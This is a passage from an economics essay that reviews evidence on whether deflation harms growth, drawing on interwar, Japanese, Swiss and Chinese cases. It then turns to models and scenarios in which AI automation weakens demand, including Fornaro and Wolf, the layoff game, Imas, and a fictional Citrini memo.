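These averages treat a one-year dip in prices the same as a decade of decline. Borio and colleagues also compared growth in the five years before and after each price peak that began a long deflation. Between the wars, growth fell from 3 percent a year to −0.6 percent. Before 1914 it slowed from 1.7 to 1.1 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. Only four long deflations began after 1947, two in Japan and one each in China and Hong Kong, and growth was slightly faster after they began than before.

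Consumer prices often fall at the same time as house and share prices, so the study tried to separate them. For 33 economies it estimated

change in growth = a × (consumer price peak) + b × (property price peak) + c × (share price peak) + country's average

where each peak counts as 1 in the year it occurs and 0 otherwise. Over five years, output grew about 11 percentage points less after a property price peak and 9 points less after a share price peak. After a consumer price peak the difference was close to zero, and it was not statistically significant even between the wars.

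The same method gave little support to Fisher's theory of debt deflation, since long falls in consumer prices did no more harm in countries with heavy debts than in others. But property crashes did more harm after a credit boom. When private credit was 10 percent of GDP above its trend, the loss of growth after a property price peak was about 2.7 points larger.

Borio and colleagues think the size of the losses explains this. In the American crisis of 2008, homes lost about $9.1 trillion in value and shares $11.3 trillion. A mild deflation, with consumer prices falling by 1 percent a year for three years, would have raised the real value of public and private debt by only $1.1 trillion, and lenders would have gained what borrowers lost. But if prices had fallen by nearly a quarter, as they did after 1929, the real value of the same debts would have risen by about $11 trillion.

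The failure to find a link in the interwar period is also weaker evidence against one than it seems. At the five-year horizon, the debt test included only five interwar consumer price peaks, so it could have missed even a large effect.

### Doubts about the data

Eichengreen, Park and Shin (2016), in *Deflation in Asia*, repeated the exercise with producer prices, the prices firms receive for their goods. They argue that these matter more when a firm decides how much to make. Producer prices are also better recorded for the nineteenth century, since historians later pieced together many early consumer price indexes from scattered figures for food and rent.

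The choice of price index matters most after the Second World War, when Eichengreen and colleagues count 29 long deflations by producer prices and five by consumer prices. In years of falling producer prices, output per head grew 2.1 percent on average, compared with 2.8 percent in years when they rose by less than 10 percent. When years are classified by consumer prices, the gap is not statistically significant.

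Property prices still mattered more than producer prices. In a postwar estimate that allows for all three kinds of price, a 10 percent fall in producer prices went with about 1.6 percentage points less growth in the same year, and a 10 percent fall in property prices with about 3.7 points less. Some of the link between producer prices and growth may also come from weak growth lowering prices, because a weak world economy lowers the price of oil and metals, and producer prices with it.

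Benhabib (2006), in *Moderate Inflation and the Deflation-Depression Link*, replied to Kehoe and Atkeson with a different objection, that growth may improve as an economy moves from falling prices to moderate inflation and then worsen when inflation gets high. A straight line fitted across both ranges can come out flat, which would hide the damage done by deflation.

Kaufmann (2020), in *Is Deflation Costly After All?*, thinks errors in nineteenth-century price data make the deflations of that period look harmless. Suppose total money income grows by 2 percent in a year and prices really rise by 1 percent, so output grows by 1 percent. If a faulty index shows a 1 percent fall in prices, the year is counted as deflationary and output appears to have grown by 3 percent. To avoid this error in measuring output, Kaufmann used American industrial production, which statisticians estimated without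 a price index.

Using a single price index, Kaufmann found that industrial growth was 2.1 points lower in years of deflation. The shortfall grew to 4.5 points when he used a second index to check the first, and to 7.6 when he allowed for both indexes making the same mistakes. British years of deflation also had higher unemployment and weaker investment. The size of the correction depends on how often both indexes are wrong together, which he had to estimate by applying nineteenth-century methods to modern prices. Even so, his results make it hard to treat the flat averages for 1870–1913 as proof that falling prices did no harm.

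### Prices that fall because output rises

Prices can fall because customers have less to spend or because goods have become cheaper to make. In the chair factory, a better machine might cut the labor needed for a chair from 4 hours to 3.6. With pay at $20 an hour and the same 25 percent markup, the price falls to 1.25 × 3.6 × $20 = $90. The same staff can now make 1,111 chairs a month instead of 1,000. If all of them sell, the factory still takes in $100,000 and still pays $80,000 in wages.

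The chair's price is 10 percent lower, as it would be if a lack of customers had forced the seller to cut it, but nobody's money income has changed. Mortgages and rent take the same share of pay as before, and an hour's work buys 11 percent more of a chair. A fall in demand, by contrast, reduces money incomes.

Economists' usual example of this "good" deflation is the late nineteenth century. From 1880 to the mid-1890s, prices fell in the United States, Britain and Germany while output grew and technology improved quickly. *Good versus Bad Deflation* (Bordo, Landon Lane and Redish, 2004) puts the rate of deflation in most countries at 1 to 3 percent a year, but does not attribute it to productivity alone. World gold production was low and flat until about 1890, which limited growth in the money supply under the gold standard.

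To estimate how much each cause contributed, Bordo and colleagues measured how output, prices and money moved together and sorted the unexplained movements into three kinds by their lasting effects. They assumed that a gain in productivity lowers prices only for a time, because cheap exports draw in gold, which pushes prices back up. Any permanent change in prices therefore had to come from the supply of money. This assumption largely settles, before any data are examined, that money is the cause of a lasting deflation. Their finding that tight money had little effect on output in these years is more informative. They think firms and workers of the time responded to a fall in spending mostly by accepting lower prices.

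That is how defenders of falling wages and prices expect an economy to behave, and the period is probably their best evidence. But the evidence does not extend to every country. In *Is Deflation depressing?*, Bordo and Redish found that tight money before 1896 explained more of the movement in output in Canada than in the United States. They concluded that most of the period was neither clearly good nor clearly bad deflation, since rising productivity and scarce money both contributed.

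### Japan's slow deflation

Japan's share and land prices collapsed in the early 1990s after a credit boom. Growth slowed sharply, but consumer prices did not begin their long decline until 1998. Over the next fourteen years they fell by just 4 percent, or about 0.3 percent a year.

Japan's output per head grew by 6 percent between 1991 and 2000, compared with 26 percent in the United States, according to Borio and colleagues. From 2000 to 2013, while prices drifted down, it grew by 10 percent, close to America's 12. Japan was also ageing quickly, so its output per person of working age grew faster, by more than 20 percent, about twice the American figure. Japan's weakest years came after the property crash and mostly before the deflation.

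Pay fell too. Bonuses, which Japanese employees usually receive twice a year, let employers cut pay without touching basic salaries. Figures in Herr and Kazandziska's MR Online article imply that special payments, mostly bonuses, fell by 44 percent between 1998 and 2004. Firms also hired more part-time and temporary staff, who earn less. Regular employees fell from 83 percent of employees outside farming in 1982 to 68 percent in 2002. Most unions bargain with a single company and exclude part-time and temporary staff. Unemployment rose from about 2 percent in 1990 to nearly 6 percent in 2003, so a union that accepted a pay cut could reasonably think it was saving its members' jobs.

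The economist Hiroshi Yoshikawa blames the deflation on these falling money wages. In *Expectations Cannot Impact Wages, a Key to Raising the General Price Level*, he argues that a central bank cannot raise pay by changing what people expect. In the price equation, if the work in a chair and hourly pay each fall by 1 percent a year and the markup stays the same, the price falls by about 2 percent a year. For the price to rise by 2 percent instead, pay would have to rise by about 3 percent.

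Japanese supporters of monetary stimulus, who became known as reflationists, thought that deflation had caused the stagnation and that the Bank of Japan could end it. In April 2013 the bank began buying assets on a huge scale and promised 2 percent inflation within about two years. In late 2016, consumer prices excluding fresh food were 0.4 percent lower than a year before, and the bank postponed its deadline again. Yoshikawa called the policy a failure. *Deflation and money*, which he wrote with Aoyama, Fujiwara and others, also questions whether creating money works when interest rates are at zero.

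According to an article from The Tokyo Foundation, the bank's governor dismissed the idea that wages might stay flat while prices rose. Almost ten years later he conceded that 2 percent inflation would be hard to sustain without significant raises. Supporters of reflation can answer that people never believed the bank's promise of higher inflation, a problem Krugman foresaw in 1998. Borio and colleagues attribute most of Japan's weakness to the property crash and the ageing population, and only a minor part to deflation.

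### Japan's raises since 2023

In 2015 Tsutomu Watanabe, a University of Tokyo economist who tracks prices, proposed a wage-led response in which the Bank of Japan would drop its inflation target and aim for higher wages. According to The Japan Times' *BOJ must adopt pay goal as deflation looms, price professor says* (2015), he thought people were cutting back because they expected prices to rise faster than their salaries.

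Large raises did arrive, though the bank never adopted his target. Japanese unions and employers negotiate wages each spring in talks called the *shunto*. Yamazaki and Sugiyama reported for Reuters that members of Rengo, the largest union group, won average raises of 3.58 percent in 2023, 5.10 percent in 2024 and 5.25 percent in 2025. Jiji Press' *Japan Unions Clinch 5.01 Pct Wage Hikes in 2026 Shunto* (2026) gives an average of 5.01 percent for 2026, and 4.69 percent at unions of fewer than 300 members. Jiji Press' *Major Japanese Companies OK 5.37 Pct Pay Increase on Average* (2026) gives the employers' federation's figure for large companies, 5.37 percent. Arakawa's *2025 Shunto* (2026) reports that the 2025 round also led to raises for government employees and a higher minimum wage, which officials had frozen during the deflation.

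These percentages overstate the rise in average pay. They include the regular raises employees get with age and service, which add little to a firm's wage bill when young workers replace retiring ones. Most Japanese workers also don't belong to a union.

The raises support part of Yoshikawa's argument, since years of monetary easing had not produced them. But the raises did not start the inflation. Prices rose first and pay followed, which is the price-led order, although much of the push came from costs and scarce labour. Yamazaki and Sugiyama attributed the raises to inflation and a shortage of workers, and a government official told them that employers now felt obliged to give raises that beat inflation. Households have been slow to respond. In a July 2026 digest, JILPT (2026), Japan's labour policy institute, reported that real spending by workers' households was 1.1 percent lower than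 a year earlier, while the government's index of current business conditions was improving.

### Do pay cuts save jobs when prices fall?

Japanese unemployment stayed low by international standards even at its peak, which the economists Kuroda and Yamamoto attributed partly to flexible wages. *Comments on “Is Downward Wage Flexibility the Primary Factor of Japan's Prolonged Deflation?”* disputes this because unemployment had responded little to slumps throughout the postwar period. Until the early 1990s, Japan had enough inflation for employers to lower real pay without cutting money wages, so workers' willingness to accept money wage cuts could not explain the weak response in earlier decades.

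Switzerland offers a cleaner test. In January 2015 its central bank unexpectedly stopped holding down the franc, which rose by 10 percent, and consumer prices fell by 1 percent. *Are deflation and wage rigidities harmful?* (Funk and Kaufmann, 2021) uses social security records and a survey of firms to follow two groups of workers through the shock. The first group's pay had not changed in 2014, which suggests that their employers were reluctant to cut it. The second group had taken a small pay cut that year. The two groups should otherwise have been similar.

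After the franc rose, workers with frozen pay lost 12 percent of their earnings from work relative to other workers, and 5 percent of their total income after unemployment benefits made up some of the loss. They were also 1.2 percentage points more likely to be unemployed. Funk and Kaufmann estimate that, across the whole economy, rigid pay lowered median earnings by 1 percent and raised the number of unemployed by more than 2 percent.

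This is good evidence that an employer who cannot cut pay will cut jobs. It does not show what happens when all employers cut pay together because, like the comparison of French industries, it cannot detect a loss of spending that affects both groups equally. Switzerland also exports much of its output, so it is the kind of economy where Kobielarz and Spallek expect flexible wages to help most.

### China

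China has had long spells of falling producer prices while consumer prices kept rising. *The diffusion and dynamics of producer prices, deflationary pressure across Asian countries* reports 52 consecutive months of falling producer prices up to June 2016, when they were 12.7 percent below their 2011 peak. In 2015, producer prices fell by 5.2 percent while consumer prices rose by 1.4 percent, so a study based on consumer prices would not count that year as deflationary.

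For a long time, China's falling prices looked like the harmless kind. Eichengreen and colleagues note that productivity had been growing by 6 percent a year, which let Chinese firms cut prices and stay profitable. That explanation became harder to defend as productivity growth slowed, and they cite earlier research that found weak demand had mattered at least as much.

China's next deflation began in late 2022, during a property slump. By September 2024 the GDP deflator, the broadest measure of prices, had fallen for five quarters, according to Bloomberg's *China’s deflation is starting to snowball into lower pay, igniting a dangerous spiral* (2024). Entry-level salaries in industries the government favours, such as electric cars and renewable energy, were almost 10 percent below their 2022 peak. A sales engineer at an aluminium firm that was selling at a loss told Bloomberg that his income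 had dropped to less than a tenth of its previous level and that he was struggling to pay his mortgage. His case illustrates Fisher's problem, in which debts become harder to repay as incomes fall. Across the whole economy, however, money incomes were still growing, with nominal GDP up 4 percent on the year.

Yi Gang, a former head of the central bank, said that month that fighting deflation should come first and called for more public spending. In 2025 the government instead campaigned against "involution", its term for competition in which firms undercut one another until nobody gains. A revised competition law, in force since October 2025, bars online platforms from forcing sellers to sell below cost. The American industry codes of 1933 had a similar aim, and Keynes's objection to them applies here too, because banning low prices doesn't give customers more money to spend.

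### What keeps a deflation mild

Borio and colleagues' figures for the Depression and Japan show how differently deflations can turn out. The last two columns below are derived from the fall in prices.

| Episode | Fall in consumer prices | Output | Price fall per year | Rise in real value of a fixed debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 1929–33 | Almost a quarter | Fell almost a third | About 7% | About a third |
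| Median of 15 countries, 1929–33 | 18% | Fell 7% | About 5% | 22% |
| Japan, 1998–2012 | 4% | Grew slowly | 0.3% | 4% |

The speed of the fall matters most when interest rates are at zero. If people had expected prices to keep falling at the Japanese pace, the real interest rate would have been 0.3 percent, compared with about 7 percent at the American pace.

The United States lost far more output than the median country although its prices fell only somewhat further, and the speed of the decline does not explain the difference. Its share prices fell 67 percent, compared with a median of 51 percent, and waves of bank failures destroyed savings and cut off credit. Japan also had a property crash, and its banks were badly damaged, but they did not fail on the American scale. A modern government that protects deposits can prevent such waves of bank failures even if it cannot stop prices from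 falling.

Slumps since 1970 also suggest that deflation does not easily reinforce itself. Meier (2011), in *Up or Down*, examined 25 episodes in advanced economies in which output stayed at least 1.5 percent below potential for more than two years. Inflation fell in all but two, in which it started very low and rose slightly. If weak demand alone were enough to start a spiral, inflation that started near zero should have kept falling.

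Sticky wages are one likely reason, but they give only partial protection. In Japan employers cut bonuses and hired cheaper staff, and in China they offered less to new recruits, so the average wage can fall even if no employee takes a cut in basic salary.

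## The case that automation causes a demand collapse

The slumps described so far began with a crash in share or property prices, a banking panic or a shortage of money. Automation could also cause a slump. When a machine takes over a job, some of the worker's pay goes to the machine's owner, and owners of capital tend to save more of their income than workers do. Unless someone else spends more, total spending falls just as the economy becomes able to produce more.

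Withers argues that no company gains by being the only one to raise pay, and the same reasoning applies to cutting jobs. A company that replaces its staff with automation keeps all the savings, while most of the lost sales fall on other companies. Economists call this loss a demand externality.

### A slump with a fixed interest rate

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy of workers and capital owners, who are a tenth of the population. Workers spend everything they earn. Owners like holding wealth as well as consuming, so they spend only a little of any extra income. Production consists of many tasks, and advances in AI raise the share of tasks that machines can do. That share is also capital's share of income, so if machines do 40 percent of the tasks, owners get 40 percent of income and the labour share is 60 percent.

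Suppose output is 100, the share of tasks done by machines rises from 40 to 43 percent, and the central bank holds the real interest rate constant. If output stayed at 100, workers would earn and spend 3 less. Owners would receive 3 more, but with Fornaro and Wolf's numbers they spend only about 5 cents of each extra dollar, or 0.15. Firms therefore sell about 2.85 less and lay off workers, who then cut their own spending, which leads to further rounds of cuts. In the end, output falls by about 7.

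The exact figure comes from a short equation. Since workers spend all their pay, their purchases use up exactly the labour share of output, and the rest has to go to owners' consumption or to investment:

J × Y = owners' consumption + investment

Here Y is output and J is capital's share, so J × Y is also the income that capital earns. At a fixed real interest rate, both items on the right depend only on that income. Owners spend according to their wealth, which is worth more when capital earns more, and firms buy machines according to what the machines will earn. Only one level of capital income balances the equation, and it does not change when AI improves. In the example it is always 40. If J goes up, Y has to come down in proportion:

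new output ÷ old output = old capital share ÷ new capital share = 0.40 ÷ 0.43 = 0.93

Output drops by 7 percent. Owners' income stays at 40, so workers bear the whole loss, and their income falls from 60 to 53. The model's formulas imply that this loss comes from layoffs, with employment about 13 percent lower and the real wage of people who keep their jobs about 1 percent higher.

With everyone employed, the same technology would raise output by about 10 percent, from 100 to 110, but the economy produces only 93. Producing some of the missing output would require new machines, which firms don't buy when they expect weak sales. Fornaro and Wolf call their numbers "highly speculative". They chose 10 percent as a middle value between Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will add about 1 percent to output over a decade and much more optimistic estimates.

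### The paradox of productivity

Each firm automates because a machine does the task more cheaply, which lets it cut its price and sell more. But in this model every task earns the same share of total spending, so when output falls by 7 percent, real revenue falls by 7 percent at every firm, including those that automated. Automating is profitable for each firm acting alone, but when many firms do it, they can all end up selling less, which Fornaro and Wolf call the paradox of productivity.

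How much automating firms sell depends on how much the machine saves them. With Fornaro and Wolf's numbers, a machine does a newly automated task for about 23 percent less than a worker would. The automating firms cut their prices and sell about 21 percent more units, while other firms sell 7 or 8 percent fewer. The automating firms' unit sales would fall too only if the machine saved them less than about 7 percent. The paradox is strongest for technology that is barely cheaper than the workers it replaces.

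### Could the central bank prevent it?

The 7 percent slump assumes that the central bank does not respond. If it adjusts interest rates to keep everyone employed, the model produces a boom, which Fornaro and Wolf expect to begin with a burst of inflation. The risk of a slump returns later. Heavy investment in new machines first pushes up the natural rate of interest, but once that investment slows, the rate falls below its starting point because workers have a smaller share of income to spend.

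Fornaro and Wolf simulated this in an economy where safe bonds initially pay 0.5 percent more than inflation. After some years, full employment would need a negative real rate. The model's central bank cannot cut the real rate below zero, a limit chosen for simplicity, so the economy falls into a liquidity trap. A trusted 2 percent inflation target would lower that limit, so it would take a bigger shift in income to trap the central bank. They also cite Sophia Cho and John Williams at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, who found that the natural rate and the labour share have tended to move together, as the model predicts.

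This result depends most on the gap in spending habits, but the gap need not be as wide as Fornaro and Wolf assume. In the invented economy used earlier, where the gap is smaller, a fall in the labour share from 60 to 57 percent lowers output by about 5 percent if other spending stays the same. Boehm and colleagues' results suggest that the gap may be even smaller, though they do not show what the richest households do with a lasting rise in income.

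The model also leaves out ways in which AI could create work or speed up growth. If people expected much faster growth, for example, firms would invest more and owners would spend more. Fornaro and Wolf say they are not predicting a slump or even calling it the most likely outcome.

### Why firms would not hold back

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) presents a game in which every firm automates even though it can see that layoffs shrink its own market.

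In their main example, seven identical firms sell to the same market. Each has a number of tasks, and one worker does each task. They set the wage at 1, which is easier to follow as $100. AI does a task for $30, so automating it saves $70. Fitting AI into the business costs almost nothing for the first tasks, but gets steadily harder and costs $100 for the last one. Workers spend half their income on what these firms sell. When they lose their jobs, new work or benefits replace 30 percent of their pay. Owners spend nothing in this market. The sales lost for each automated task are

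ℓ = λ × (1 − η) × w = 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35

where λ is the share of income that workers spend in the market, η is the share of lost pay that they get back, and w is the wage.

The seven firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only $5 of sales. It keeps automating until fitting AI into the next task costs as much as it gains, which is $70 − $5 = $65. That happens at 65 percent of tasks. If the seven firms decided together, they would count the whole $35 and stop at 35 percent. With N firms, a saving of s per task and a friction k, which is the $100 cost of fitting AI into the last task, the formulas are

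what each firm does = (s − ℓ ÷ N) ÷ k

what would suit them jointly = (s − ℓ) ÷ k

gap = ℓ × (1 − 1 ÷ N) ÷ k

which here gives a gap of 30 percentage points. The table works out the results in dollars per original worker.

| Tasks automated | Saved on tasks | Cost of fitting in AI | Sales lost | Change in profit | Workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| 35% (best for the firms jointly) | 24.5 | 6.1 | 12.3 | +6.1 | 75.5 |
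| 65% (what they do) | 45.5 | 21.1 | 22.8 | +1.6 | 54.5 |
| All | 70 | 50 | 35 | −15 | 30 |

Both sides would be better off if every firm automated 35 percent instead of 65, but no firm can bring that about alone. If six firms automate 65 percent and the seventh stops at 35, the seventh loses $2.90 per worker instead of gaining $1.60. If the other six stop at 35 percent, the seventh gains $10.60 per worker by automating 65 percent, compared with $6.10 if it also stops at 35. Each firm does best at 65 percent whatever the others do, so each would have a reason to break any voluntary agreement.

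The firms in this example still make slightly more than they would without AI, but they can also end up worse off. Suppose AI costs $80 a task and nothing to integrate. Automating a task then saves $20, which is more than the $5 it costs the firm that does it but less than the $35 it costs all the firms together. So every firm automates every task, and each loses $15 per worker.

More competition widens the gap between how much firms automate and how much would be best for them as a group. A monopolist would bear the whole loss and stop at 35 percent, while firms with thousands of rivals would automate almost 70 percent. Cheaper AI raises the actual level and the best joint level by the same amount, so the gap doesn't change. AI that produces more per task than a worker does widen the gap. Each firm then also hopes to take customers from its rivals, but market shares stay the same because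 all the firms automate.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas show that lower pay does not close the gap either. If the wage in their example fell to $80, firms would automate 46 percent of tasks instead of 65 percent, but automating 22 percent would be best for them as a group. The pay cut would save many jobs but hardly change workers' total income, which would be about $54 per original worker.

### What the layoff game leaves out

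Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue in a working paper that firms automate too much, which is a different claim from the economy collapsing. In their main model, a task produces the same amount whether a person or AI does it, and the price adjusts until everything sells. The lost spending therefore lowers prices but not output. Sales cannot fall to zero, because some demand comes from outside the market and displaced workers keep part of their income. Firms in the model therefore never reach the "boundless productivity and zero demand" that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas warn of in their introduction.

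The fall in sales also depends on owners spending nothing in the market. In the example, a displaced worker loses $70 of income after counting benefits and pay from new work, and the firm saves the same amount. If owners spent half of their profits in the market, as workers do with their pay, the layoff itself would not reduce sales. Firms would still automate more than is best for them jointly, at 61 percent instead of 35 percent, because owners as a group gain nothing by selling to one another. Excessive automation can therefore occur without a fall in total spending.

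The share of lost pay that workers get back matters just as much. The gap would disappear if displaced workers found jobs that paid as well, and firms would automate too little if the new jobs paid better. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas note that many workers displaced in the past suffered large and lasting earnings losses, but say that new jobs may appear fast enough to keep the problem too small to detect. They describe their result as identifying "a structural vulnerability rather than diagnosing an active crisis".

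### The 2028 scenario

The idea became famous through Citrini Research's *The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), a fictional investment memo dated June 2028 that looks back on a crisis caused by AI. According to Fortune (2026), the firm's founder, James Van Geelen, wrote it with the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah. Its preface calls it "a scenario, not a prediction". Axios' *The AI doom-and-gloom scenario captivating Wall Street* reported that the post launching it drew 19 million views in a day, and Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026) said the memo had fuelled a sell-off in shares.

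| Date in the scenario | Invented event |
|---|---|
| Early 2026 | Companies begin replacing office workers with AI, and profits and share prices rise |
| October 2026 | The S&P 500 share index peaks near 8,000, and US job openings fall below 5.5 million |
| Early 2027 | AI agents shop around for consumers, cutting the fees of card companies, estate agents and delivery apps |
| April–June 2027 | The United States is in recession |
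| July–September 2027 | New claims for unemployment benefit reach 487,000, and software companies default on private loans |
| November 2027 | Markets crash as the losses spread to life insurers |
| June 2028 | Unemployment reaches 10.2 percent, shares are 38 percent below their peak, and house prices in San Francisco are down 11 percent in a year |

The scenario depends on companies buying more AI as their sales weaken. Citrini Research imagines a company that cuts its annual spending on staff from $100 million to $70 million and raises its spending on AI from $5 million to $20 million. Its total costs fall by $15 million even though its AI budget quadruples. Better AI lets companies lay off more people, who then spend less, so the companies that sell to them cut costs by buying more AI. In an ordinary recession, falling sales discourage investment, but Citrini describes this loop as having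 "no natural brake".

Neither formal model contains such a loop. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, output falls and stays low. In the layoff game, firms stop at 65 percent because integrating more AI costs too much. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite the scenario as an example of treating the process as unstoppable, and ask why firms that see the danger would not restrain it. Their game explains why competition weakens that restraint, but it does not show that each round of layoffs causes another.

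The scenario also differs from the models in who loses income. Citrini Research says that the top tenth of earners account for more than half of American consumer spending, and that white-collar workers drive about three-quarters of discretionary spending. It imagines that a 2 percent fall in white-collar jobs cuts discretionary spending by 3 or 4 percent. In the scenario, spending drops two or three quarters after the layoffs because highly paid workers can draw on savings first.

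Debt then makes the slump worse, much as Fisher described. In one of the memo's examples, a product manager earning $180,000 loses her job and ends up making $45,000 as a driver. A $3,000 monthly mortgage payment would go from a fifth of her income to four-fifths, even if prices did not fall. Her lender judged the loan safe because it expected her income to last, and the memo considers what would happen to a $13 trillion mortgage market if many such judgments proved wrong at once.

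In Citrini Research's scenario, the labour share falls from 56 percent in 2024 to 46 percent in 2028. In Fornaro and Wolf's formula, the matching rise in capital's share, from 44 to 54 percent, would lower output by about 19 percent if the real interest rate stayed fixed. That is a smaller drop than the American one after 1929, but much larger than in an ordinary recession. Citrini Research argues that cutting interest rates could not help much, because the layoffs do not come from tight credit. In Fornaro and Wolf's model, however, lower rates can restore full employment whatever started the slump, as long as the central bank has room to cut.

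Axios questioned whether companies could shed staff so fast and whether the US government would fail to respond. The scenario also describes "Ghost GDP", output that the national accounts record but that never circulates through the economy. In those accounts, however, every dollar of output is a dollar that someone spends and someone earns. What companies save on pay goes to AI suppliers, to owners or to customers through lower prices. Spending falls only if the people who receive the money save more than others want to borrow and invest, and in the scenario the largest technology companies invest $150–200 billion a quarter in data centres. The trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal within days (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, Fortune).

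### How far the labour share would have to fall

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the University of Chicago economist Alex Imas examines what it would take for AI to shrink the economy. He starts with an island of 100 workers and 10 owners, where people live on fish and coconuts. Each owner eats 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day and wants no more. If machines take over only the fishing, the workers move to the coconut groves and may be better off, since fish are now cheap. If machines take over both, the workers earn nothing, and the owners want only 200 of the 10,000 items the machines could supply each day.

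His model turns this into numbers by splitting spending into a baseline amount, which people spend whatever their income, and a part that rises with income. Workers spend 90 cents of an extra dollar and owners 20 cents. With a labour share of s,

output = baseline spending ÷ (0.8 − 0.7 × s)

In Imas's example, a labour share of 60 percent and baseline spending of 38 give an output of 100. Imas then supposes that AI cuts the labour share to 5 percent and prices by 30 percent. People already have most of what they want, so cheaper goods raise baseline spending only to about 40. Output falls from 100 to about 52.

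If people respond more strongly to low prices, the result changes completely. The formula gives the labour share below which output shrinks.

| Baseline spending after prices fall | Output shrinks if the labour share is below |
|---|---|
| 38 (no change) | 60% |
| 40 | 57% |
| 50 | 43% |
| 60 | 29% |
| 80 | No labour share is low enough |

The argument therefore depends on people running out of things to want. Imas gives the example of artificial light, which fell in real price by a factor of 40,000 between 1800 and the 1990s without people using 40,000 times as much of it. But people with enough light have found other things to buy, such as air conditioning and foreign travel, and AI may create new products that wealthy owners want.

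This version of the model also assumes that nobody invests what owners save. Imas relaxed that assumption in a second version, where investment starts at 15 percent of output. After the labour share collapses, investment would have to exceed half of output to keep output at 100. If interest rates cannot fall far enough to raise investment that much, output drops to about 37. Firms have little reason to build so many new machines when few people can buy the products.

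Imas says AI will "probably not" shrink the economy. He argues that a contraction would take nearly complete automation, owners who have all they want, no new products worth investing in and a government that does nothing. He finds it hard to believe that all four would occur together, and expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it. He adds that workers could be much worse off even while GDP grows.

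Imas also describes a model by Seth Benzell and colleagues in which automation shrinks the economy by reducing saving. Young workers save for retirement out of their wages, and their savings pay for new buildings and equipment. As software takes over more work, wages fall, the young save less, and the capital stock shrinks. In one simulation, national income first rises by 7.8 percent and then falls to 4.2 percent below where it began, with wages 25 percent lower. With a higher saving rate, the same technology leaves people permanently better off. Such a country would need more saving, rather than the extra spending needed in Fornaro and Wolf's slump.

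### Households that differ in more ways

Dividing households into workers who spend and owners who save is a crude simplification. Other models include many kinds of household, which hold both money they can spend right away and assets that are harder to sell, so even a well-off family may spend most of an extra dollar. Fornaro and Wolf cite a 2026 paper by Hyunjoon Lim, *Automation, Income Distribution, and Aggregate Demand in a Two-Asset HANK Model*, which explores a variant of their argument in such a model.

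Bayraktar's *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) also models unequal households, who save partly as insurance against losing income. Automation lowers long-run consumption if many workers are exposed to it, retraining goes badly, existing equipment becomes obsolete and few people own the machines. Consumption and output rise if AI raises productivity strongly, works alongside people and has many owners. Wages and returns on capital adjust in this model until markets clear, so consumption falls because of lower incomes and less capital, not because goods go unsold. Bayraktar compared the model with evidence on AI adoption, investment, pay, share ownership and spending habits, and concluded that today's economy is close to the boundary between the two outcomes.

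## The case that automation brings a boom or inflation instead

Automation causes a demand collapse only if nobody else spends the money that employers save on wages. Economists who doubt there will be a slump think that firms building data centres and shareholders whose wealth has grown will spend much of it, and that wages will buy more as goods get cheaper. They also expect displaced workers to find new kinds of work and firms to automate less when sales weaken. If demand is still too weak, central banks can cut interest rates.

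### Investment and wealth

In the invented economy, output fell from 100 to about 95 when the labour share dropped from 60 to 57 percent and other spending stayed at 30. If other spending had risen to 31.5, output would have stayed at 100. Purchases of chips, buildings and power equipment could supply the extra 1.5.

John Williams, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, thinks AI is already adding to demand in this way. In a speech on 23 November 2026, which Sahm (2026) discusses in *Work to Do*, he credited AI with an investment boom and with supporting consumer spending by making households wealthier.

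Much of the equipment comes from abroad, however, and an imported chip adds nothing to spending on American output. According to EconoTimes' *AI Investment Pullback Could Slow U.S. Consumption Through Falling Stock Values* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn compared American investment in computers and software with imports of computing equipment and semiconductors, and found that the two could nearly cancel out. He argued that an AI investment bust would therefore do little direct damage to GDP. For the same reason, the boom replaces less lost consumer spending than the amount invested. If half of the new equipment in the invented economy came from abroad, firms would have to buy an extra 3 to keep output at 100.

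Construction also has to continue for as long as the labour share stays low, and voters may slow it down. J.P. Morgan Asset Management counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres in the 2026 midterm elections, and 40 went against development (Cameron, 2026, *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*).

The argument about wealth challenges the assumption that owners spend very little of what they gain. Chinn cites an estimate by Bigot and Espic that rising share prices account for about half of the 2 percent growth in American consumption in 2025. The estimate assumes that households spend 2.7 cents a year out of each extra dollar of share wealth, while Fornaro and Wolf assume 1 cent.

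Suppose a company replaces a worker and its profits rise permanently by $1 a year. If investors pay $20 for each dollar of permanent annual profit, shareholders become $20 richer and, at Bigot and Espic's rate, spend 54 cents more a year. A worker with an MPC of 0.9 would have spent 90 cents of that dollar, so the shareholders' extra spending replaces three-fifths of the worker's lost spending. At Fornaro and Wolf's rate, it replaces a little over a fifth.

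Share prices can rise years before the profits arrive, so this spending may come before most of the layoffs. It can also disappear quickly. If consumption falls by 2.7 cents a year for each dollar of lost share value, a $1 trillion fall in share values would lower it by $27 billion a year. Chinn thinks such a fall would slow the economy without stopping its growth, if nothing else went wrong.

### Would firms stop automating?

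Citrini Research's scenario has "no natural brake", because companies respond to weak sales by replacing more staff. Johnson (2026) replied in *Will Agentic AI Actually Crash the Global Economy in 2 Years?* that companies invest only when they expect a return. If consumers cut back, companies have less revenue and cash, so they would slow their spending on AI.

This applies better to the companies that build data centres, which need customers to pay for them, than to the customers themselves. The company in Citrini's example saves twice as much on staff as it adds to its AI budget, so it doesn't need to borrow. Falling sales might make it more eager to cut costs.

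The argument also conflicts with the hope that investment will replace consumer spending. If AI companies stop building when consumers cut back, automation slows, but the economy loses that investment. In the invented economy, with a labour share of 57 percent, output drops from 100 to about 90 if other spending falls from 31.5 to 28.5. Johnson's brake makes an endless spiral less likely but could deepen an ordinary slump.

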